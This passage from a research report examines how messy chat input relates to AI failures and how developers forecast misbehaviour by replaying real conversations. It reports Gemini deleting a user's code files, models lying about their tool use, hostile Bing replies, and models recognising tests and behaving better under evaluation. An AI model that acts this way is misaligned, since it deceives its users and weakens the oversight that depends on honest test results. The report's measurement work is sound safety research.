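But chance doesn't rule out the other explanations. If the garbled message raised the probability of an abusive reply from one in a billion to one in a thousand, such a reply would still be rare, but the message would be the main reason it occurred. To explain the incident, researchers need to know which parts of the conversation changed that probability.

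### A resampling test

Researchers could find out by having the same model answer the last message many times. They would keep the conversation up to that point unchanged in one version and alter one thing in each of the others:

| Version of the conversation | Result | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Last message tidied into two clear questions | Abuse becomes much rarer | Garbled last message |
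| Questions on abuse, and their answers, replaced with others on nutrition | Abuse becomes much rarer | Theme of abuse |
| User's messages rewritten to be friendly and varied | Abuse becomes much rarer | Story about an impatient machine |
| All of the above, and the original | Abuse is equally rare in every version | Chance |

Two causes might also work only in combination, so the researchers would need a few versions with two changes at once.

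The number of replies they need depends on how rare the abuse is. If each reply has a probability $p$ of being abusive, the chance of seeing at least one abusive reply in $n$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For $p$ = 1/1,000 and $n$ = 3,000, this is about 95%. So if 3,000 replies to the original conversation included no abuse, the true rate would probably be below one in 1,000. Ruling out a rate of one in a million the same way would take about three million replies. Google could avoid much of this work by calculating the probability of the original reply in each version, since the model assigns a probability to every possible next token.

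Nobody appears to have published such a test, and the closest attempts were informal. PPC Land (2024) reports that users continued the shared conversation on 15 November with the message "But I don't want to" and got more hostile drafts. By then the context included the abusive reply, and models tend to continue patterns in their own earlier replies, so the result shows that the hostility could persist but not why it began.

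One user found that the abuse occurred "pretty often if you have 1 trailing space", and that waiting or switching accounts seemed to stop it. If the user was sending the original last message, this would be evidence against a one-in-a-million accident, which wouldn't recur often. But PPC Land doesn't specify which message the user sent or how many times, and Google may have been changing the system that day.

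In *Trailing space deterministic, comfirmed A/B test*, a developer using a newer Gemini model to locate items in a photo found that the model missed three of them in 80% of scans, and traced the change to a trailing space in the prompt. This is a good example of a test that changes one thing, but missing items in a photo is a very different failure from abusing a student.

### Bing, February 2023

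Microsoft, which had far more data on Bing than outsiders had on Gemini, published a partial explanation of Bing's failures. *The new Bing & Edge*, its post about the first week of public testing, reports that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could "become repetitive or be prompted/provoked" into replies that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. Microsoft said the likely causes were that very long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering and that the model sometimes imitated the user's tone.

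Microsoft played down the second problem, writing that it took "a lot of prompting" and that most users wouldn't encounter it. Its post also mentions a few chats that lasted two hours.

On 17 February, in another *The new Bing & Edge* post, Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day. It also advised them to clear the context at the end of each session so that the model "won't get confused". Microsoft said that most people found their answer within five exchanges and that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. Even if that count includes Bing's replies, those chats had about 25 questions each, so at least 1% of chats were well within the range where Microsoft had seen problems.

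Some of the people in these long chats were deliberately testing Bing, so their cases don't count as messy input. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) describes the limit as a response to incidents in which researchers and journalists got Bing to become "emotional" or reveal internal information. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of Bing's hostility to an engineering student who had tweeted about a jailbreak, a way around the chatbot's restrictions.

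Provocation also makes the effect of chat length hard to judge. Someone trying to unsettle a chatbot may keep going for two hours, while someone looking for a train time leaves after one answer, so long chats would go wrong more often even if length itself did no harm. Microsoft gave no failure rates by chat length, or for polite and hostile users separately. Its figure of 15 questions is roughly where the company noticed trouble, and may not be a threshold in the model.

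Microsoft's two explanations make different predictions. If length confuses the model, 20 polite questions about recipes should sometimes produce muddled replies. If the model imitates tone, a short hostile chat should be enough to produce hostile replies. Both explanations could be true, and Microsoft's wording suggests it thought they were.

The limit couldn't show whether length or provocation caused the failures, because it ended long harmless chats as well as long provocations. Microsoft soon raised it to six exchanges per conversation, and later to 15 per session and 150 per day, as Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* reports. Microsoft was also updating Bing over this period, so the higher limits don't show that the original model could have handled longer chats.

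### Gemini, summer 2025

In June 2025 a user posted a screenshot in which Gemini, after failing to solve a coding problem, wrote "I quit" and said it was deleting the whole project. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling* (2025) reports that Gemini then deleted the code files it had created. In another case, which spread widely in August, Gemini called itself a disgrace to its profession, its species and "all possible and impossible universes". It then repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times, according to PC Gamer (2025).

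On 7 August Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, called this an "annoying infinite looping bug" and wrote that the company was working on a fix. That describes the repetition but doesn't explain why the text was self-critical. A model can get stuck repeating any phrase, because each copy in the context may make another more likely. TechRadar's *Google Gemini has started spiraling into infinite loops of self-loathing* (2025) reports a suggestion from the technology news site The Register that the tone came from gloomy fictional robots such as C-3PO and Marvin the Paranoid Android. Like the similar story theory of the 2024 reply, this appears to be untested.

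Later reports suggest that loops can occur without the despair. In *Gemini 3 "I should always be" derailment*, a support reply from Cursor, a coding tool, describes repetitive text as a known issue in Gemini 3 Pro, calls one case at about 300,000 tokens more extreme, and recommends starting a new chat. In *Gemini 3.1 Went Off The Rails*, the user spinalpandora50 reports getting normal responses after switching a very long conversation from Gemini to Claude. A reply on Google's forum attributed the problem to the thread's length, but Claude's normal responses suggest that length alone didn't cause the problem in every model.

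The self-critical tone has better experimental support than any behavior in the other two incidents. Soligo and colleagues found it in Gemini 2.5 when they repeatedly rejected its answers. In the August case, however, the user had left Gemini to debug a program by itself in Cursor, so no one was rejecting its answers. Error messages from the failing program may have had the same effect. Researchers could test this by giving the model the same series of failed attempts with neutrally worded error messages.

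This incident only partly fits the definition of messy input. The session was long and repetitive, but most of the repetition came from the program and Gemini's replies.

### From incidents to rates

Each of these incidents proves that a failure is possible, which is useful to a developer who believed that it wasn't. Estimating how often it happens is much harder, because most people don't publish their chats. If $N$ is the number of conversations, $p$ the share that go wrong in a given way, and $s$ the share of those that become public, the expected number of public reports is

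$$N \times p \times s$$

If one in ten million of a billion conversations goes wrong, there would be 100 failures, and if users publicise 1% of those, we should expect one report. We should also expect one report if one in 100,000 goes wrong, which would mean 10,000 failures, and users publicise one in 10,000 of those.

Collecting more incidents doesn't solve this problem. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, classifies the "Please die" reply as toxic content and records who was harmed and which company provided the model. But a list of incidents doesn't show how many conversations went well. Thousands of other students may have pasted "Listen" and "TrueFalse" into Gemini and received the right answers. Incidents are also a poor guide to causes, because people notice what was odd about a conversation after it fails.

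## Can a developer test a new model on real past conversations?

A developer with access to past conversations can have a new model answer messages that users sent to an older one, then count the bad replies. This gives an estimate of how often the model fails, which public incidents can't provide. The messages already include typos, pasted menus and bare "try again" requests, so the developer doesn't have to invent them. OpenAI uses this method and calls it deployment simulation. Its forecasts of misbehaviour have usually been close but sometimes far off, and the published results don't show whether messy input makes misbehaviour more likely.

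In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on four GPT-5 series releases. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer.

### Replaying a conversation

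The method has five steps:

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from production traffic, the conversations that real users have with a deployed model.
2. For each message they keep the prefix, which is the conversation up to and including that message, and delete everything after it.
3. The new model writes the next reply.
4. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grader model labels each reply for the known kinds. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
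5. After release, the same graders label the new model's real replies, and researchers compare the two rates.

If the random draw selects one of the shop owner's "try again" messages, the new model receives the conversation up to that point, including the older model's overlong description, and writes a single reply.

Sampling messages rather than conversations gives long conversations more weight. If 97 of 100 conversations have two user messages each and the other three have 20 each, those three supply 60 of the 254 messages, or 24%.

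The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content, such as hate or encouraging delusions, and nine involve misaligned behaviour, mostly dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Honest mistakes aren't on the list, so a model that misread "jaket" and described the wrong garment would pass if its reply was polite and sincere. The kind of misbehaviour closest to the problem of underspecified requests is seeking needless confirmation or clarification.

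### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues measure error as a ratio, so that predicting twice the real rate counts the same as predicting half of it:

$$E = \max\left(\frac{r_{\text{forecast}}}{r_{\text{real}}},\ \frac{r_{\text{real}}}{r_{\text{forecast}}}\right)$$

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5, where 1 is a perfect forecast. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both score 1.5. The same graders produce both the forecast and the real rate, so a mistake they make consistently would not count as an error.

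A developer may first want to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI's usual test for harmful content uses difficult prompts from real traffic, chosen because earlier models had answered them badly. Both this test and deployment simulation cover nine kinds of harmful content. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of one kind changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test could not predict a change. With smaller changes included, deployment simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

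The forecasts also had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of behaviour and release. A high correlation is easier to reach here because some behaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing the rates of GPT-5.2, the previous model in the study.

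Reusing the old rates turned out to be hard to beat. Williams and colleagues had registered in advance the hypothesis that simulation would beat this "no change" forecast for GPT-5.4. If a forecast rate is $p$ and graders find $K$ cases in $N$ replies, its score is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\big[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\big]$$

The score is lower, and therefore better, when the forecast made the observed count more probable. Simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average. These are some of the rates behind that result, per 100,000 replies:

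| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Seeking needless confirmation or clarification | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

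The simulation predicted that lying about tools would triple, which a "no change" forecast cannot do. It also predicted that made-up facts would become less common, but they became more common. These two results nearly cancel out in the average score. Most of the remaining deficit comes from calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents the step as a search. The simulation underestimated the rate of that behaviour by a factor of 21.

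The last two rows are closest to the harms people have reported from very long sessions. For both, the simulation predicted a small fall, but the real rate rose. If the simulation used all of the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, its forecast for delusional beliefs may rest on only about six replies, so that miss could be partly chance.

Williams and colleagues attribute the overall result to bias in the simulation and to GPT-5.4 misbehaving about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories. The simulation was closer than a "no change" forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9. But a "no change" forecast is bound to be off by at least that factor for the first group, and a developer doesn't know before release which behaviours belong to it. The simulation is probably most useful as a warning that something may change.

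The GPT-5.4 forecasts were a fair test, although the final ones came after the model's release. The researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, improved their software after the model came out, and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They made the forecasts for earlier releases in retrospect. After seeing the GPT-5.4 outcomes, they corrected two data errors, both of which had favoured the simulation.

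The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had only one success. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues report that the audit would have caught it before release. That is encouraging, but calculator hacking was fairly common, and one case isn't enough to estimate how many rarer misbehaviours an audit would miss.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users of the new model send different things, or because the replay differs from the live service. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations. Let $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ be the rate when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic, and $r(5.4)$ the rate in real use. Then

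$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The first fraction on the right compares two sets of prefixes, using the same model and replay software for both. The second compares a replay of GPT-5.4's traffic with what happened in that traffic, so any difference beyond chance comes from the replay.

The replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Even if the prefixes had contributed that whole factor to the error for calculator hacking, the replay would still have contributed a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service, and they have since fixed it.

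The older prefixes date from 11 December to 31 January and the real GPT-5.4 traffic from 12 to 26 March. Between those periods, changes in the prefixes altered no rate by more than a factor of about 2.5, which is some evidence that ordinary use changes slowly. That figure includes any effect of the older model's replies, which are part of the prefix. Seegmiller and Preum's results also support this, since models tuned on older prompts did only slightly worse than models tuned on newer ones.

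But the comparison detects a change in users' messages only if it affects one of the 20 behaviours. People could start making twice as many typos, and the rates would stay the same if typos don't affect behaviours such as lying about tools. For many behaviours, the rate also varied more from week to week within one release than between releases. Some of that variation may come from OpenAI changing the model's hidden instructions while it was in use. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent traffic, and warn that a major new feature could change how people use the model much faster.

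OpenAI's later reports suggest that the replay has improved. But in April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* called the method "still experimental" and acknowledged that its estimates were sometimes significantly biased. Personal details are removed from the conversations to protect privacy, so a replayed prefix is not always exactly what the user typed. The card says this removal may have led to replies being wrongly labelled as made-up facts.

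OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that when OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own traffic in July, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. The fifth step failed for GPT-5.5 because OpenAI had changed its software too much to fairly compare its earlier forecasts for the model with what happened after release.

Replaying a coding agent's session is harder, because the agent reads files, runs programs and contacts other systems. Giving an unreleased model access to the real systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the systems' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past responses and read-only access to network services. They then showed a judge model pairs of real and simulated sessions.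 When the imitating model had these resources, the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without them, the rate was 11.6%.

### Whether models recognise the replay as a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make test results misleading because the model may behave better in a test than in use. OpenAI reports that this awareness has influenced the results of some alignment tests. It can also grow during training. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes one long training run in which the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% in an early version of the model to 20.6% in a late one.

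Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways, using replies from GPT-5.2:

| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated ones | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate GPT-5.2 detector, when asked, labels the conversation a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions being in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model reasons about how it will be graded or overseen | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

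The detector's reasoning suggests that it relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. When it misclassified a real conversation as a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. It might well have misclassified the Michigan student's conversation with Gemini, since the student pasted in exam questions.

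The first measure shows how well a model can detect a test when asked, not how often it considers the possibility unprompted. The conventional tests were also mostly artificial. OpenAI notes that many of its tests already use real prompts and don't have this problem, so the advantage probably comes from using real text rather than from sampling it at random. Typos and stray menu headings may help a prompt pass as real, but these figures don't separate their effect from that of other signs of ordinary use.

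Newer models may be more likely to recognise a replayed conversation as a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks that the company's employees had given to earlier models. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models had produced the original sessions, so part of the gap between those sessions and Astra's replays may reflect Astra itself rather than the realism of the replay. In artificial scenarios from Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, Astra's rate was 41.1% or 50.6%, depending on how much it reasoned. The replay still seems much less recognisable than a conventional test, even though coding tasks with simulated tools are harder to imitate than a chat.

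### What a replay leaves out

The GPT-5 study left out several kinds of traffic, and some of them probably contain a lot of messy input:

- **Conversations with file attachments.** If the shop owner had uploaded her supplier's catalogue instead of pasting text from it, her conversation would not count. The forecasts for GPT-5.6 also leave out conversations that include images or other media.
- **Business and API use.** Programs send many of their requests through the API, so the study would miss much of the automated repetition that fills parts of WildChat.
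- **Temporary chats, and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models.** These people may write about different things, but nobody outside the company can check.
- **Models that answer without reasoning first.** People who use those models may send more quick, offhand questions.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card describes sampling conversations uniformly and replacing the final reply. Taken literally, that would give a conversation of forty messages the same weight as one containing only "hi".

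A replay also stops after one reply, so it can't include the user's reaction. The shop owner typed "try again" because the old model's description was too long. If the new model had written a shorter one, she might not have typed it. The replay therefore tests how the new model responds after a mistake it might not have made, and misses later mistakes that the new model's own replies would lead to.

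This could hide failures that build up over a conversation. Gemma 3's replies grew more frustrated partly because its earlier replies stayed in the context. If a developer replayed Gemma 3 on prefixes from a calmer model, those frustrated replies would be missing and the problem would look smaller. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. That suggests one reply is enough to estimate average rates, but a failure confined to a few very long sessions would hardly affect an average. Testing several turns also requires a person or program to play the user, which creates other problems.

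Replaying past conversations also can't reliably measure very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages. If a reply like Gemini's "Please die" occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of producing it. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the risky conversations and correcting the estimate for the oversampling, but they still recommend targeted tests for very rare failures.

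### Who can run such tests

All of these results come from OpenAI, which chose the behaviours, built the graders and keeps the traffic private. Anthropic has at least some of what it would need to run such tests, since it ran an automated tool over Claude conversations for Shao and colleagues. But that study only labelled replies that users had already received, and did not have a new model write different ones.

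Outside evaluators often have to invent their scenarios. OpenAI reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises, the model often reasoned that the setting might be simulated and sometimes correctly pointed out inaccuracies. Williams and colleagues also replayed the public WildChat conversations and got less accurate but still useful forecasts.

### Separating messy prefixes from clean ones

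Neither Williams and colleagues nor OpenAI's system cards report separate rates for messy and clean prefixes. A forecast of 20 cases per 100,000 replies could therefore mean a rate of 20 for everyone, or 10 for people who type carefully and 90 for the one person in eight who makes typos.

OpenAI could look for such a difference in data it already has. Suppose one in eight of the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations contains a typo, the share estimated for prompts stored in software. At the overall rate of 35.2 per 100,000, about 31 of those 87,500 conversations should include calculator hacking. If the graders found 62, typos or something that goes along with them would clearly matter. For the delusional beliefs category, at 5.2 per 100,000, the expected number is between four and five, and even a doubling would be hard to tell from chance.

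A better test would replay each messy prefix twice, once as the user sent it and once with the spelling corrected, because people who make typos may also ask about different things. Many of the flaws in the replay would affect both versions alike and largely cancel out. OpenAI now compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one for the same reason. Some labels would change by chance, as in the typo experiments, so researchers would also need to replay some prefixes twice without changing them to measure how often this happens.

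Correcting spelling and deleting a pasted cookie banner are easy. "Try again" is harder to clean up, because a clearer version would have to explain what was wrong with the last reply, and the user never did. Shortening a long session could remove details that the new model needs to answer.

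## Can outsiders test models on public conversations, and how should they sample them?

Outside researchers can replay public conversations instead of private ones, and for ordinary chat the results are roughly right. To check this, Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models (o3 and four GPT-5 series "Thinking" models) write a new final reply to each of about 100,000 WildChat conversations. A judge model labelled the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll compared the resulting rates with those in real use, which they estimated from OpenAI's private records, using roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model.

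### How close the forecasts came

The WildChat forecasts were off by about a factor of three on average. For a real rate of 30 per 100,000 replies, that would mean a forecast of 10 or 90. Some errors were much larger, and the range covering 95% of the forecasts extended to a factor of 11. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.65. Williams and colleagues compared WildChat directly with recent private conversations for three of the models, and found a mean error of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with the private conversations.

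WildChat can reveal faults specific to one model. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared in the replay at about the same rate as in real use, although the conversations long predate the model. But small differences between models are hard to detect this way. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better on a given behaviour, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

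The forecasts were worst for six kinds of misbehaviour that Sheahan and Carroll associate with tools and agents, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background. Their average error was about 37 times as large as for the others. Only about five of the 95 forecasts (19 behaviours for five models) were off by more than a factor of 11, so a few very large errors probably account for much of that average. Forecasts for coding agents could be even worse, because WildChat contains little tool use and the real rates came from ChatGPT, where long agent tasks are much less common than in OpenAI's coding product.

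Outsiders would also usually lack the models' private reasoning, which Sheahan and Carroll's judge could read but companies rarely release. Hiding this reasoning from the judge raised the mean error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6 to 4.0, but it made forecasts of how often models conceal uncertainty about three times worse. The replays also ran with ChatGPT's full safety software, while outsiders normally use the API, which can give different results from the chat page. WildChat contains only conversations with OpenAI's models, so it may predict other companies' failure rates less well.

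### Agreement with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare companies. They sent 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of those models had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated audit, which uses invented scenarios to bring out serious failures such as deception and resistance to oversight. The WildChat and Petri rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order, and their rank correlation was 0.973.

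The agreement is surprising, because a request for help with an essay gives a model little opportunity to resist oversight. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and are uncertain which is correct. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency to behave well that carries over to high-stakes situations. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend mostly on common faults, such as invented facts and badly judged refusals, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about rare and serious failures.

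Some of the agreement may also come from the models' release dates. Both methods show similar trends over time, and any two measures on which newer models score better will produce somewhat similar rankings. The judge is an OpenAI model, so it may also favour other OpenAI models. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and may share the same bias.

None of these comparisons separates messy conversations from clean ones. Outsiders could separate them, because they can read the conversations, but their results would depend on how they sampled the conversations.

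### Conversations or turns

Suppose a dataset contains 100 chats, of which 95 have two user turns and five have 200. The long chats are 5% of the conversations, but they contain 1,000 of the 1,190 turns, or 84%. A random sample of turns, like the one in OpenAI's private replays, would therefore come mostly from long chats.

The measured failure rate depends on whether testers sample turns or conversations. If every reply in one of the long chats is faulty and all other replies are fine, 1% of conversations go wrong but 17% of replies do. The first figure is closer to the share of users affected, and the second to the share of the model's output that is faulty. The 17% comes from a single chat, so testing more of its turns would reveal little about other users' chats.

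Sheahan and Carroll sampled conversations and replaced only the last reply in each, so in a chat with 200 replies they would not have tested the first 199.

The choice of sample can change how models compare. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes a version of Chatbot Arena in which users can keep chatting after they vote, with a new pair of models each time. One session had 118 votes. LMArena counts each session once in its statistics on what people ask, so that long sessions don't dominate, but it uses every vote to score the models. Including the later votes lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Conversation length may not be the only reason, since the Gemini models' results fell less when the previous reply came from another Gemini model.

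### Rare failures

A failure that occurs in 0.003% of conversations has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000, by the same calculation as for the abusive Gemini reply. If it appeared exactly once, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in four million to one in 18,000.

A random sample is less likely to catch a rare failure if it occurs only with one kind of messy input. In WildChat's first release, 3.7% of conversations go past ten exchanges, so a random 100,000 would include about 3,700 of them. A failure would have to occur in about 0.08% of these long conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once, which is 27 times the rate needed across the full sample.

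### Oversampling the messy sessions

Researchers can measure rare failures by deliberately sampling more of the conversations they care about. Suppose long, garbled sessions make up 0.1% of traffic and the model fails in 1% of them. A uniform sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about 100 such sessions and about one failure among them. A researcher who instead draws 10,000 sessions from that group should find about 100 failures, enough to estimate the failure rate to within about a fifth of its value.

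The remaining 90,000 can come from everything else. If the failure rate there is 0.02%, the results would be:

| Group | Share of traffic | Sessions tested | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, garbled sessions | 0.1% | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| Everything else | 99.9% | 90,000 | 18 | 0.02% |

Simply adding these up gives 118 failures in 100,000, or 0.118%, which is more than five times too high because the sample contains far too many garbled sessions. To correct this, the researcher weights each group's rate by its share of traffic:

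$$0.001 \times 1\% + 0.999 \times 0.02\% \approx 0.021\%$$

The same sample therefore gives both an overall rate and a usable rate for the people who send garbled text. The overall estimate remains sound even if the program that sorts the conversations makes mistakes, because a garbled session it misses stays in the other group and can still be selected. The 1% would then describe only the sessions the program recognised.

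Public data may not contain enough long, garbled sessions. If they make up 0.1% of traffic, collecting 10,000 different ones takes a pool of ten million conversations, and the newer public release of WildChat has about 3.2 million. An outsider could expect to find about 3,200 such sessions there, including 32 failures. That is enough for a rough estimate of the failure rate, though a far better one than a single failure would allow.

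### What benchmark filters remove

Most tests built from real chats use a much smaller and more selective sample. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *WildBench*, reduced WildChat to 1,024 tasks. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, reduced 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts to the 500 in Arena-Hard, or one in 400. Their filters remove much of what the shop owner sends:

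| Kind of input | WildBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Very short messages | Drops requests under 10 tokens | Drops groups of trivial prompts such as "hi" |
| Long pasted text | Drops requests over 3,000 tokens | No length filter described |
| Repeated templates | Drops near-copies and keeps one conversation per device | Drops duplicates |
| Long sessions | Drops conversations of more than five exchanges | Drops all conversations with more than one exchange |
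| Vague or garbled requests | Reviewers drop "nonsensical" tasks | Favours prompts that leave no ambiguity |
| Simple requests | Drops tasks that three models all rated easy | Drops prompts that meet fewer than six of seven criteria, such as complexity |

Neither set of filters checks spelling, so a difficult request with typos could pass. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) gives examples of prompts scored on similar criteria. A bare "hello" meets none of them, while a request that begins "writen ten different sentences" meets three, including specificity, despite the misspelling. That request would still fall below Arena-Hard's threshold because the task is simple.

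This filtering makes model rankings agree better with human votes. Li, Chiang and colleagues compared 250 prompts that their method selected from WildChat with 250 random ones. Model rankings from the selected prompts had a correlation of 0.915 with rankings from human votes, compared with 0.455 for the random prompts. The selected set is therefore better for ranking models at low cost, but a score on it can't show how often a model fails on what people usually send. Two models that score similarly on hard, well-written tasks could also differ widely on fragments.

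*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable social behaviour in chatbots, started from 3.2 million WildChat queries. The researchers looked for English small talk in which ChatGPT's first reply broke one of their design rules, then merged duplicates and removed similar queries, which left 322.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that LMArena removes duplicates from conversations before releasing them, so outsiders receive data that is already partly cleaned. In the study's sample of 197,217 raw single-exchange conversations from Chatbot Arena, removing duplicates cut an average of 20% of the prompts, with a peak of 26.5% in March 2025.

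Some of that repetition differs from ordinary use. LMArena's *How Many User Prompts are New?* found that duplicates were mostly greetings, popular trick questions such as how many r's are in "strawberry", and prompts that one person had sent to several models on the same day. Greetings also occur in everyday chats, but the other two come largely from people comparing models.

A better approach would be to keep one copy of each repeated prompt and a count of its copies. The researcher could replay the prompt a few times and weight the result by the count. It also matters whether the copies come from one person or many. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, inspected WildChat conversations that began or ended with the same 50 characters. When the copies came from several users, most were from bots, and the researchers removed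 them all. When the copies came from one user, they kept the two earliest. The shop owner's ten requests would fall into the second group, but a test of repetitive input needs all ten, in order and with the replies between them.

### How old the conversations are

Sheahan and Carroll's WildChat conversations end in May 2024, when few chatbots could use tools for long tasks. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports that the newer release runs to 31 July 2025. Even its latest conversations are therefore well over a year old.

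Newer data isn't necessarily closer to ordinary use. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that user messages in the newer WildChat release average 1,993 tokens, up from 296 in the first release, while conversations have shrunk from about 2.5 exchanges to 1.6. The programs that flooded the service with templates after September 2024 probably explain much of this change. A researcher who wants to study people would have to separate out that traffic first.

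ShareChat contains 142,808 conversations from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, up to October 2025. Yan and colleagues collected them from links that users had made public. *sharetrawl* (2026), which extends ShareChat every week, had 244,484 conversations by September 2026, more than 100,000 of them from that year. Its maintainers warn that people share what is "interesting, impressive, funny, or outrageous". Few people would publish a conversation that consists of "try again" and a slightly shorter product description, so these collections may be current but still lack the dullest kinds of messy input.

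*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest public source for coding agents, a collection of almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who chose to log their work, with over 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. Users corrected, rejected or interrupted the agent in about half of all turns. The sessions are linked to public code, so an outsider could often restore the files as they stood at the time, which helped make OpenAI's simulated coding sessions realistic. The programmers are early adopters, and no one appears to have checked whether replaying their sessions predicts real failure rates.

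Public conversations are also weaker tests because developers can train on them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes an experiment in which copies of one model were tuned on different mixtures of data. The copy tuned with no Chatbot Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with a small Llama model on Arena-Hard. The copy tuned with 70% Arena data won 49.9%, but scored no higher on a general knowledge test. Partly for this reason, Zhao and colleagues kept 14,743 conversations out of WildChat's public release for WildBench. Anyone who replays the public part should check whether the model's developer has used it for tuning.

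### Consent and privacy

The collections differ in what their users agreed to. WildChat's users gave explicit permission for publication, whereas *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) relied on its website's terms of use. People in ShareChat and sharetrawl published a link to their chats, which is not the same as agreeing to take part in research. Yan and colleagues see some benefit in this, because people may behave differently if they know researchers will read their chats. sharetrawl's maintainers approve each access request by hand, forbid attempts to identify anyone, and delete conversations on request. None of these arrangements includes consent from third parties, such as a colleague whose email a user pastes in.

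Protecting privacy can also remove messy input. Like OpenAI, WildChat's researchers removed personal details from the text, including names, phone numbers and web addresses. The LMSYS-Chat-1M team instead tried to remove every conversation that contained personal information, which probably excluded many pasted letters and emails.

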